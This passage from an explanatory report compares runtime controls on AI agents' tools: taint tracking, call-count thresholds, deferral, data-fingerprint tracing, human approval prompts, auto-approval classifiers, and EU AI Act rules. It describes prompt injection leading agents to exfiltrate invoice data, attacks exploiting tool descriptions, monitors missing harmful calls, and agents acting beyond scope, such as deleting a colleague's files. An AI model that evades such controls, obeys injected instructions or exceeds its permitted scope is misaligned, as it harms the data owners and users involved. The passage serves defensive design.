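*Taint* is a mark on a session recording that it has touched sensitive or untrusted data. Microsoft's DSCC, whose first phase checks combinations of tools before the agent starts, has a second phase that tracks taint while it runs. Like the first phase, it covers sensitivity but not trust. Each session has a classification C and a transmission prohibition φ, as a tool's policy does. When the agent opens a file or a table, DSCC finds that resource's own values, Cᵣ and φᵣ, in a catalogue and updates the session:

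C ← max(C, Cᵣ) and φ ← max(φ, φᵣ)

Neither value can fall before the session ends. Before each call, DSCC applies three guards, and revokes the whole session if any of these conditions holds:

- **Session guard:** the session has touched data that must not leave, and the requested tool is outbound.
- **Resource guard:** the call would open data that must not leave, and the agent has an outbound tool attached.
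- **Policy guard:** the combined policy from the first phase prohibits transmission, and the requested tool is outbound.

Schneider and colleagues demonstrate this in three scenarios. A research agent reads only public data and posts a summary to Slack without being blocked. An analysis agent reads salary records and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, so DSCC blocks the upload and revokes the session. Another agent opens a restricted legal memo in its first call, and DSCC stops it when it tries to contact an outside service in its second call.

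Three walkthroughs show how the rules work but can't establish how often the rules are wrong. The walkthroughs also fit poorly with the rest of the design. All three agents combine a tool that the catalogue rates Confidential with an outbound one, so the first phase would have blocked all three from starting, in either mode. In the salary and memo scenarios, the agent opens prohibited data while it has an outbound tool, which should trigger the resource guard. Schneider and colleagues instead let the read succeed and stop the agent at the next outbound call, as the session guard alone would do.

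If the first phase is on, the runtime phase is mainly useful when data turns out to be more sensitive than the tool's label, for example when a file reader rated Public opens a restricted document. A company that wants to allow an email before a ledger lookup but refuse it afterwards has to relax the first phase and drop the resource guard. It must also label the ledger with both a classification and a prohibition, because all three guards depend on the prohibition. The catalogue's policy for database tools doesn't include a prohibition.

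### The invoice agent, call by call

Suppose the company wants the agent to acknowledge suppliers' invoices. It raises the ceiling to allow email, moves the agent to the high tier and puts that tier's safeguards in place. The host applies only the session guard, and order records are marked as not allowed to leave the company.

| Call | Marks on the session beforehand | Decision | Marks added |
|---|---|---|---|
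| 1. Read the supplier's email | None | Allow | Untrusted text |
| 2. Email the supplier "Invoice received" | Untrusted text | Allow | None |
| 3. Look up order 4417 | Untrusted text | Allow | Confidential data that must not leave |
| 4. Email the supplier "Invoice received" | Both | Refuse | None |

Calls 2 and 4 are identical, and neither contains ledger data. The host refuses call 4 because the model now has the order record in its context and could include part of it in a message, and a rule based only on the session can't detect whether it has done so. For this message, the refusal is a false alarm. Under DSCC, the session is also revoked, which prevents any further tool calls even though the agent may not have finished checking the invoice. Refusing only the email would protect the ledger equally well, but ending the session makes more sense if the host suspects that someone has taken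 control of the agent.

Call 2 is safe because the agent has read nothing except the supplier's own message. If it had also read another supplier's email, the acknowledgement could have leaked that email's contents. The company therefore has to label messages by sender, since a single label for the mailbox would either allow such leaks or block every acknowledgement.

The host can't undo call 2, so if someone later discovers that an attachment the agent had read was confidential but unlabelled, the higher rating comes too late for that email. A log of what each session had read before each outbound call would at least show the company which messages to investigate. An agent that shares a folder with a supplier while its session is unmarked could also save ledger data there later, through a tool the host considers internal. The host should mark the folder as an outside destination as soon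 as the agent shares it.

### RATION's running totals

DSCC tracks the data an agent has touched, whereas *RATION*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, tracks how much the agent has done. Before a task starts, a language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails, and assigns the task to a category. The list of permitted tools comes from past harmless runs in that category. So do three thresholds, each set at the 95th percentile of those runs, for total calls, calls that change something or contact a third party, and tokens used.

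A program without a language model then checks every call. If a call breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the list, RATION blocks it. If a call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. If the invoice agent's threshold is eight calls, for example, RATION holds the ninth call, then the thirteenth, then the nineteenth. An agent that insists can continue, so the thresholds only slow down an agent that an attacker controls.

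Each threshold is set so that about 5% of ordinary runs exceed it. With three thresholds, between 5% and 15% of ordinary runs would exceed at least one, depending on how often the same runs exceed several. For an agent that checks 200 invoices a day, that is 10 to 30 false alarms a day. Each causes little disruption, because RATION questions the agent instead of calling a person.

On DTap, the hardest of four public benchmarks, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks under attack. On the other three, attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. Each row of the breakdown adds one control to those above it, to show where the protection came from.

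| Controls in use | Attacks that succeed, DTap (telecom tasks) | Attacks that succeed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits on each call | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Explicit limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Behavioural thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the gain comes from limits that RATION fixes before the agent starts. Totals matter, especially on AgentDyn, but thresholds based on past behaviour added nothing on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn, those thresholds stopped more attacks, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 partly because attacks on them still worked often enough to measure, so newer models would probably start from lower attack success rates.

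RATION has two weaknesses for agents that discover tools. First, it assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Up to 15.7% of attacks optimised against RATION itself succeeded on the telecom tasks, mainly by exploiting those descriptions. Restoring trusted copies of the descriptions before each run reduced this to 1.2%, but a company has such copies only for tools it has already approved. Second, if a request fits no known category, RATION permits every available tool and applies the highest thresholds from any category. A new tool that is blocked in familiar tasks therefore becomes available in unfamiliar ones, where a company would probably want more caution.

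### AARM's option to wait

Sometimes a host lacks the information to allow or refuse a call. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies a system that can also defer one. Published in February, AARM is a specification with no test results. It allows five decisions: allow, deny, modify the arguments, ask a person, or defer. It requires a deferral in these cases:

- A rule needs a fact about the session that isn't available yet.
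- Two rules of equal priority give different answers.
- The system produces a confidence score, and the score is below the company's threshold.

If the ledger's label hasn't arrived when the invoice agent tries to send an email, AARM holds the email. Calls that depend on the email's result also wait, while other calls should go ahead. If nobody resolves the question within a time limit, AARM denies the call. AARM also limits how many calls can wait and denies new ones beyond that limit, so a confused agent can't queue calls endlessly.

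AARM treats unlabelled data as having the highest sensitivity, whereas DSCC treats it as Public. AARM's default is safer for newly discovered tools, which rarely have labels. But under that default, one call to an unlabelled currency converter could stop the invoice agent from sending any email for the rest of the session.

One of Errico's example rules denies email to outside addresses once a session has touched personal data. If the rule covered confidential data instead, it would give the same results as the four-call trace above, and AARM can deny the email without ending the session. AARM also lets context loosen a rule. For example, a policy might normally forbid deleting records, but AARM could allow it, or ask a person, if the user had requested "clean up my test data". AIRGuard never lets a risk judgement loosen a rule. Errico's approach avoids pointless refusals, but it is safe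 only if the system bases its judgement on the user's own words, because other text in the session, such as a supplier's email, could make a harmful action look like part of the task.

Errico suggests detecting drift by comparing the meaning of each action with that of the original request. A model turns both into lists of numbers, and the distance between them is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Errico sets no universal threshold for this distance. The method could catch an agent that starts an invoice check and ends up reading strategy documents. It would be less likely to catch the theft of a rival's prices, because an email about prices is close in meaning to a request about an invoice. Errico estimates that the comparison adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds to each action, compared with less than one millisecond for a fixed rule.

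Every decision produces a signed record of the action, the session's context, the identities involved and the rule that applied. Errico also recommends a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, which makes any later change detectable. A gateway can keep this log without changes to the agent, but it can't record anything that bypasses the protocol, such as a shell command. Code inside the host has access to more context, including the user's request, but a bug or a missed connection can let calls bypass it.

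### Tracing data and permission with AGATE

A session mark applies to everything the agent does afterwards. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead assesses each call that crosses a protected boundary by who authorised it and where its data came from.

AGATE accepts authorisation only from the operator's settings and from approvals reported by the host. Each approval applies to one session and to the exact arguments, so an agent that changes the recipient needs a new one. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A sentence in an email or a memory file claiming that the user has already agreed does not count as approval. AGATE also asks for fresh approval when an agent repeats an external action on the same target, even if the content has changed.

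AGATE traces data by storing fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text from files, web pages and tool results. When a call would send text out, AGATE compares that text with the stored fingerprints. After the agent has read the ledger, AGATE can therefore refuse an email that copies a line from it but allow one that says "Invoice received".

This precision can lead AGATE to block harmless actions and allow risky ones. In six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks, AGATE refused at least one action. Of the eight refusals, five involved legitimate reuse of text, two came from confusing file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. The test didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result. The invoice agent could easily run into the same problem, because a reply to a supplier may quote an order number that also appears in the ledger. AGATE also refused one request connected with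 a permanent deletion, but after the agent rewrote the arguments, a later deletion call to the dummy tool went through.

When an operator permits tools broadly, AGATE relies more on its data check, which rewording can defeat. In 12 business scenarios, AGATE refused 5 times over authorisation and 23 times over data when the operator had given general permission for 22 tools. When the operator had given general permission for none, it refused 11 times over authorisation and 8 times over data. A higher count doesn't mean that AGATE stopped more attacks.

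In the next case, the invoice agent reads the ledger before it sends its first email. The company has permitted the email tool, the clerk's request names the supplier, and past invoice checks involved similar emails. AARM uses the adapted rule about confidential data. The designs would produce the following decisions.

| Content of the email | DSCC | AARM | RATION | AGATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Invoice received" | Refuse and end the session | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
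| A line copied from the ledger | Refuse and end the session | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| The same facts in other words | Refuse and end the session | Refuse | Allow | Allow |

RATION allows all three because its limits cover recipients and amounts, not what the agent has read. A session mark is safer for confidential prices, since its downside is a few unnecessary refusals. AGATE's exact approvals could then let individual messages through.

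All of these checks are limited to what the host can observe. On one host, Zhang and colleagues recorded an effect about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, with no matching event in AGATE's records. Some hosts also don't let an outside program stop a call. In the version the researchers tested on OpenCode, a coding agent, AGATE could only flag a problem, so the rating would change after the action had gone ahead.

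### When may a rating fall?

If labels only accumulate, a long session eventually reaches the top rating and stays there, a problem security researchers call *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of agent systems and measured how much the labels reduced their usefulness. The loss depended substantially on the number of parts and how tools were distributed among them, and some structural features had a rank correlation with the loss of up to 0.96. No design avoided the loss entirely, so they conclude that systems also need a way to lower labels.

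*APPA* (2026) gives a proof of how labels collapse. A session's label includes the set of people who may receive its data, and a new source can shrink that set but never enlarge it. Suppose a supplier's email may go to the clerk and the supplier, while an order record may go to the clerk and the finance director. After reading both, the agent may report only to the clerk. If it then reads a source that the clerk isn't allowed to receive, it may not report to anyone.

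The cleanest remedy is to keep the mark from rising. APPA lets a company register a trusted transformation, whose output carries a declared label instead of the original data's label. The invoice agent could use a small fixed program that compares the invoice with the order and returns only "match" or "no match". The order record would never enter the model's context, so the session could still email the supplier. But the declared label has to be right. A supplier who submitted many invoices with different totals might work out a confidential figure from the answers, so the company should also limit the number of comparisons.

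Someone can make an exception after sensitive data has entered the session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes *declassification*, which releases chosen sensitive data, from *endorsement*, which lets the agent treat chosen untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. A narrow exception is safer than clearing the session's mark. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a release works once and covers one agent, one destination and one exact piece of content. For example, the host could release "Invoice received" to a particular supplier while the session stayed marked, but changing a word would require a new release.

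The agent's own model shouldn't grant these exceptions, because hidden instructions may already have influenced it. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a language model point out evidence for a release but not authorise one by itself. If sources disagree about a label, SafeFlow keeps all of their labels.

Good behaviour can justify lowering some risk ratings. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) combines trust, stability and risk into a score. An agent gains authority only after several consecutive scores above a threshold plus a margin, and loses it immediately after a sharp drop. The margin keeps an agent near the threshold from repeatedly gaining and losing authority. This method suits a session that the host restricted because of an odd burst of calls, but not one that has read the ledger, because the order record is still in the model's context after 20 normal calls.

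Starting a new session removes the mark safely only if the data is gone too. The host has to clear the model's context and check memory, saved files and handles for remaining data, or carry the mark over with them. For the invoice agent, the simplest arrangement is one session per invoice, with the acknowledgement sent before the ledger lookup.

The tier of record should fall more slowly. If the company removes the email tool, it must also withdraw the permission to send email, or the agent could regain that ability through another tool. An assessor can then rescore the agent and restore the medium tier if nothing else has changed since the last assessment.

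## When should a person approve a new tool or a higher tier?

Somebody has to decide whether an agent's tier may rise, just as an assessor decides whether it may fall. The host's rules could decide this in milliseconds, but a person may have information the host lacks, for example that the company is in a legal dispute with a supplier and its lawyers want to see every message first. A manager who accepts a risk also has to answer for it later. While a call waits for a person's reply, it can't do anything irreversible.

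These benefits depend on the approver considering each request properly, which people do badly when they receive dozens of them. A company should therefore save human approval for decisions that are rare, hard to reverse or outside its written rules. Connecting a new outbound tool and moving an agent to a higher tier both qualify, but most individual tool calls don't.

### Approving a tool, a call or a tier

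| Decision | Question for the invoice agent | Who should answer | How long the answer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | May the host offer `send_message` to the agent? | Whoever maintains the list of approved tools | Until the tool changes or the approval expires |
| Call | May this email go to this supplier? | The clerk | One call |
| Tier | Will the company accept an agent that reads the ledger and emails outsiders, and pay for high-tier safeguards? | The manager responsible for the risk, after an assessor rescores the agent | Until the next assessment |

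Many hosts don't clearly separate approving a call from approving a tool or a higher tier. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to email a financial report. If the user clicks "Always Allow", the agent can from then on email any attachment to anyone. The user meant to approve one call but approved the tool, and may have raised the agent's tier without anyone rescoring it. Model Context Protocol notes that most hosts treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions, so a user can approve tools even earlier, by installing the server.

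### How people respond to prompts

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app listed at installation. Those users at least had only one list to review before installing an app. A coding agent chooses its commands as it works, so its user may face dozens of requests a day.

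According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Most commands are safe and an attentive user would approve them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

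The testers weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic sells the classifier, so the gap may be smaller for developers on their own projects. Other studies found more attentive reviewers. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary short prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those that went beyond the assigned task. But these participants only had to review requests, and bad requests were common, making up half the requests in one study and seven of 18 in the other. Anthropic's test, with one bad command per session, is closer to ordinary work.

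People also say they are inattentive to permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That would help with a file deletion, but they might not look as hard at a tool that only retrieves information, even if it completes a dangerous combination of tools.

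Experienced users are more likely to stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though some of the change may be users adjusting a default they disliked. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reasons were to supply technical context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Interrupting the agent also can't undo an action it has already completed, such as sending an email.

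The same study estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's programming interface were irreversible. If the estimate is right, asking a person to approve only those calls, rather than every call, would remove more than 99% of prompts. But Claude classified the calls, and it judged each one separately, so a harmless-looking call that completes a harmful sequence would count as reversible.

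According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents regard approval prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes, while enterprises want more tool annotations than the protocol offers. In March 2026, no MCP host displayed annotations in its approval prompts. About 17% of users had turned on GitHub's read-only mode, which removes the need for many confirmations. The rest may include both people who need write access and people who never considered the setting.

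### Letting a classifier answer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, and since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on several plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decides:

1. Tools on a fixed list of harmless ones, such as file search, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder.
2. Other calls, including those to outside tools, go to a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's calls. It answers yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
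3. If it would block the call, it reconsiders the same information with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.
4. A blocked agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results, so neither those explanations nor text from a malicious web page can influence its decision. This also limits what it can check. For the invoice agent, it could check that the agent had looked up an order and was sending an email, but not whether a price in the email came from the ledger.

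| Anthropic's test data | Error measured | First answer only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Harmful calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most for an overeager agent, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

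The classifier looks better in later data from ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An independent test had much less favourable results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agents' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions outside the permitted scope. In one example, a user asks an agent to remove old files without saying whose, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's.

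Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, so the checkers had not been told about them. Yang and colleagues then replayed the same actions after adding a statement of the permitted owner, environment and software component.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
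|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stronger models were a poor substitute for a written rule. They didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to finish its reviews, and Claude Code blocks an action when the review gives no answer. Written rules also improved the agents' own choices. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the limits included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

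These statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they had none of the gaps that a company's own rules would have. Even complete rules weren't always enough. In one run, Codex rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Anthropic's testers faced obviously dangerous commands, whereas the actions in Yang and colleagues' study were wrong because of limits that nobody had written down. A company that uses a classifier for the invoice agent should give the classifier the agent's authority ceiling in writing and still enforce that ceiling through credentials.

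### Dividing decisions between people and programs

| Arrangement | Main cost | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A program decides and a person handles exceptions | Writing the rules and answering the exceptions | Calls that the program wrongly passes |
| One approval covers a class of tools | Less control over each tool | Harmful calls within the class, and tools in the wrong class |
| A second team reviews each tool | Delay and staff time | Misuse of a tool that passed |
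| Approvals expire | Repeated reviews | Harm before the expiry date, and careless renewals |

In OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the host allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. OpenAI has replaced many human approvals with a reviewing agent, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of what it checks. The reviewer checks only actions that need permission to cross the sandbox's boundary, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that broad permission rules often remove that boundary. If such a rule already covered the email tool, the reviewer would not check its use.

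Hossain and colleagues tested a program that traces where data came from and blocks forbidden actions. It cut the number of attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. When records were incomplete, blocking every uncertain case reduced completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. This seems the best use of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer still won't see a harmful call if the program allows it without marking it uncertain.

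**One approval per class.** Yan asked 35 people without software backgrounds to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, compared with 60% for people who were asked about every action. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

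The comparison is somewhat unfair to class rules because Yan assigned later recruits only to that group, and a user might welcome some of the extra actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who write their own rules will be stricter. Sorting tools into classes also causes errors. When a language model sorted them using their definitions, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

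Narrower classes work better. Li and colleagues' program offers approvals limited to particular folders, recipients or effects, and prompts the user again when a call exceeds those limits. In a replay of 50 real work sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded an earlier approval. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and a blanket "Always Allow" caught none. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode is meant to detect dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user approved before.

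Security staff, acting as a second team of reviewers, can examine a tool's code, credentials and effect on the tier, which a clerk in the middle of an invoice can't. An agent with five servers would need nine or ten decisions a month, by the earlier estimate, so the team could keep up with one such agent but not with hundreds. A second reviewer also adds little if both reviewers approve requests without checking them. Two people who each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch only about 25%.

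Putting an expiry date on approvals removes access that nobody needs any more and forces somebody to reconsider old decisions, but it also creates work. A company with 100 approved tools and 90-day approvals would have about 400 renewals a year, and people may treat those as casually as any other prompt. A tool can also change the day after it is approved, so an approval should lapse early if the tool's definition changes or the agent gains another tool or credential.

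### What must a reviewer see to judge the email tool?

The operator's one-line description of `send_message` is accurate, but it covers only a small part of what the reviewer needs.

| What the reviewer needs | Answer for the invoice agent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What can the tool do? | Send any text to any address | The tool's definition |
| What can the agent already read? | The confidential ledger and every supplier's emails | The host's list of tools and credentials |
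| Who could influence the agent? | Anyone who writes to the mailbox | The mail system |
| What limits the recipients? | Nothing, because the credential permits sending to anyone | The credential and network rules |
| What happens to the tier? | It rises from medium to high | An assessor |
| Why does the agent need the tool? | To acknowledge invoices | The accounts department |

The definition contains only the first answer. Even an honest operator couldn't supply the others, because they concern the company, not the tool. The last answer may be enough to decide, since a reviewer who knows the mail system might point out that it can send automatic acknowledgements without the agent. The company can then refuse the tool and keep the agent in the medium tier.

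Suppose instead that the company wants the agent to write to suppliers when an invoice and an order disagree. An automatic reply can't do that. The responsible manager must first accept the high tier and put its safeguards in place, and the host should limit recipients to verified suppliers. The remaining question is who approves each email.

Approval prompts often give people too little information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in current products display a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. It found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 and that users had turned on automatic approval in 80.

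Hossain and colleagues measured how much it helps to give people better information when they review an agent's request. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, with 20 volunteers for each version of the prompt.

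| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Stating the consequence made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with or without it.

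The clerk should therefore see the company's rule, the exact recipient and text, and where any confidential details came from, for example "This message contains a price from another supplier's order." At 33 seconds each, approving 200 emails a day would take nearly two hours, and the clerk would probably stop reading well before the end. If only ten invoices a day have discrepancies, approving the emails about them would take under six minutes. As in AGATE, each approval should cover only the exact message the clerk saw.

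## What do laws and official guidance require when an agent's tools change?

The tiers, ceilings and approvals described so far are a company's own choices. The European Union's AI Act also sorts AI systems into risk classes, and it places legal duties on companies that supply or use "high-risk" systems. Because the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, a new tool can make an agent much more dangerous without changing its legal class, and even a read-only tool can move an agent into the high-risk class.

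### How the AI Act classifies an agent

The Act divides responsibility between two main parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its work. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider.

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Under Article 6, that purpose can make a system high-risk in two ways. The first covers products such as medical devices, and their safety components, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product. The second covers particular uses in eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement. Article 6(3)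 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, unless it profiles people.

This test isn't based on how many tools or permissions an agent has. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that "agent" isn't a legal term in the Act. Two agents with the same design can be subject to very different legal duties if one screens job applications and the other summarises meeting notes.

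Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For recruitment systems, the provider does this without an outside body.

### When does a new tool require a new assessment?

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to an AI system is a *substantial modification* if it happens after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters the purpose that was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, even if the same deployer continues to use it.

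Under Article 43(4), if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and wrote into the technical documentation don't count as substantial. An agent that attaches a tool doesn't clearly "continue to learn", because its model stays the same. But Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, so a provider could argue that a documented range of tools needs no new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that this choice determines who has to reassess the system later. It is still unclear how precise the plan must be.

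Adding a tool can count as a change. Schnurr lists added external tools among the changes that may alter a system's risk, and *Update Opacity* (2026) includes changes in how a system connects to outside software. The table applies the two final conditions to an agent that a provider has already assessed for ranking job applicants, assuming the provider planned none of these tools.

| New tool | Does the purpose change? | Does it affect compliance? | New assessment? |
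|---|---|---|---|
| Reads recruiters' free times from a calendar | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Scores applicants' video recordings | Perhaps | Yes, accuracy and bias | Very likely |
| Rates existing staff for promotion | Yes | Yes, it uses different data | Yes |
| Sends email to any address | No | Perhaps, cybersecurity | Arguable |

The email tool is the hardest case. The agent still ranks applicants just as accurately, but an application with hidden instructions could now make it send other people's files to an attacker. Schnurr suggests borrowing the method of draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a very similar definition of substantial modification. The method is to check whether an update opens new routes for attack or makes known risks more likely. By that test, adding the email tool looks like a substantial modification.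 Adding a read-only tool would also look like one if the agent already had the other two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, a company doing a new assessment of a modified product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification leaves unaffected. This saves a lot of work when a change has a narrow effect, but the provider has to check a new tool for composition risk before deciding which tests to skip.

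A series of small additions could also avoid reassessment because none is substantial by itself. Schnurr proposes that regulators consider periodic checks of the additions' combined effect, but acknowledges that these would add to companies' costs.

### Who becomes responsible for the changed agent?

Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

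- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A company that bought an agent can therefore become its provider by attaching a tool. The original provider must normally help with information and technical access, but Article 25(2) exempts it if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the company might have to assess an agent whose inner workings it can't examine.

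Article 25(4) is particularly hard to meet when tools are discovered at runtime. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a tool the system uses, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. Tools that suppliers make public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. A contract can't be negotiated with a server's operator in the fraction of a second it takes to fetch a tool list. A high-risk agent could therefore attach commercial tools only from suppliers that already have agreements with its provider.

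### When do the rules apply?

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026. Its recitals cite delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for assessing systems. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope reports that the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

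Under Article 111, systems already in use when the high-risk rules start are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. An old recruitment agent could therefore stay outside the rules until somebody adds a tool that changes its design significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Official guidance is also incomplete. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). These are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Separate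 guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification are in preparation.

### The invoice agent attaches a payment tool

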